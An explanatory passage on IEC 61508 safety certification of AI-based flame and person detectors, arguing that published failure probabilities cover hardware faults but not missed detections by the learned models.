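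The stated PFDavg is 0.000017, far better than SIL 3 requires. The failure rates in the manual show where this number comes from. Undetected dangerous faults occur 0.00645 times per million hours and can stay hidden for up to 90 days, or 2,160 hours. Detected ones occur 2.55 times per million hours and last four hours. Together they give

0.00000000645 × 2,160 / 2 + 0.00000255 × 4 ≈ 0.000017

The published figure therefore covers only hardware faults and excludes fires that a working detector fails to recognise. If the network missed one fire in 1,000, the true failure probability would be about 60 times the published one.

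FM Approvals left software out of the PFDavg, which is normal under IEC 61508. But the convention suits a pressure trip better than a flame detector. Reviewers can reasonably hope that a short trip program contains no dangerous errors, whereas every flame detector misses some fires, such as those that are too small or too far away. MSA's manual lists the FL5000's approval for flame detection separately from its "SIL 2 & SIL 3 Capable" rating. The flame tests give distances and average response times, but no probability of a miss. A plant that entered 0.000017 in a LOPA would therefore be assuming that the network recognises practically every fire.

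Video detectors have certificates too, though not all use learned models. exida's *Safety Automation Equipment List* includes a SIL 2 detector, the Dräger Flame 5000, which looks for the characteristics of flames in colour video. The entry mentions signal processing and "software algorithmics" but no machine learning, so it is not clear evidence that an assessor has accepted a learned camera system at that level.

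A clearer case is Invanta's NeuraSafe, a camera sensor that uses AI to stop a machine when a person enters a danger zone. The Czech company's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the sensor had been certified at SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of the standard, and called it the first camera sensor of its kind to be certified. Technický týdeník, a Czech trade paper, reports that TÜV issued the certificate. Invanta was already working towards higher levels.

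Detecting people who enter a robot's zone is usually a high-demand function, because they can enter many times a day. Even at SIL 1, such a function may fail dangerously no more than once in 100,000 hours. If someone enters once an hour and missed people count as dangerous failures, the sensor may miss no more than one entry in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would require about 300,000 entries without a miss. Invanta's announcement gives neither a miss rate nor the conditions of the certificate, such as the permitted lighting, clothing and distance. A buyer would need both to judge whether the sensor can replace a fence.
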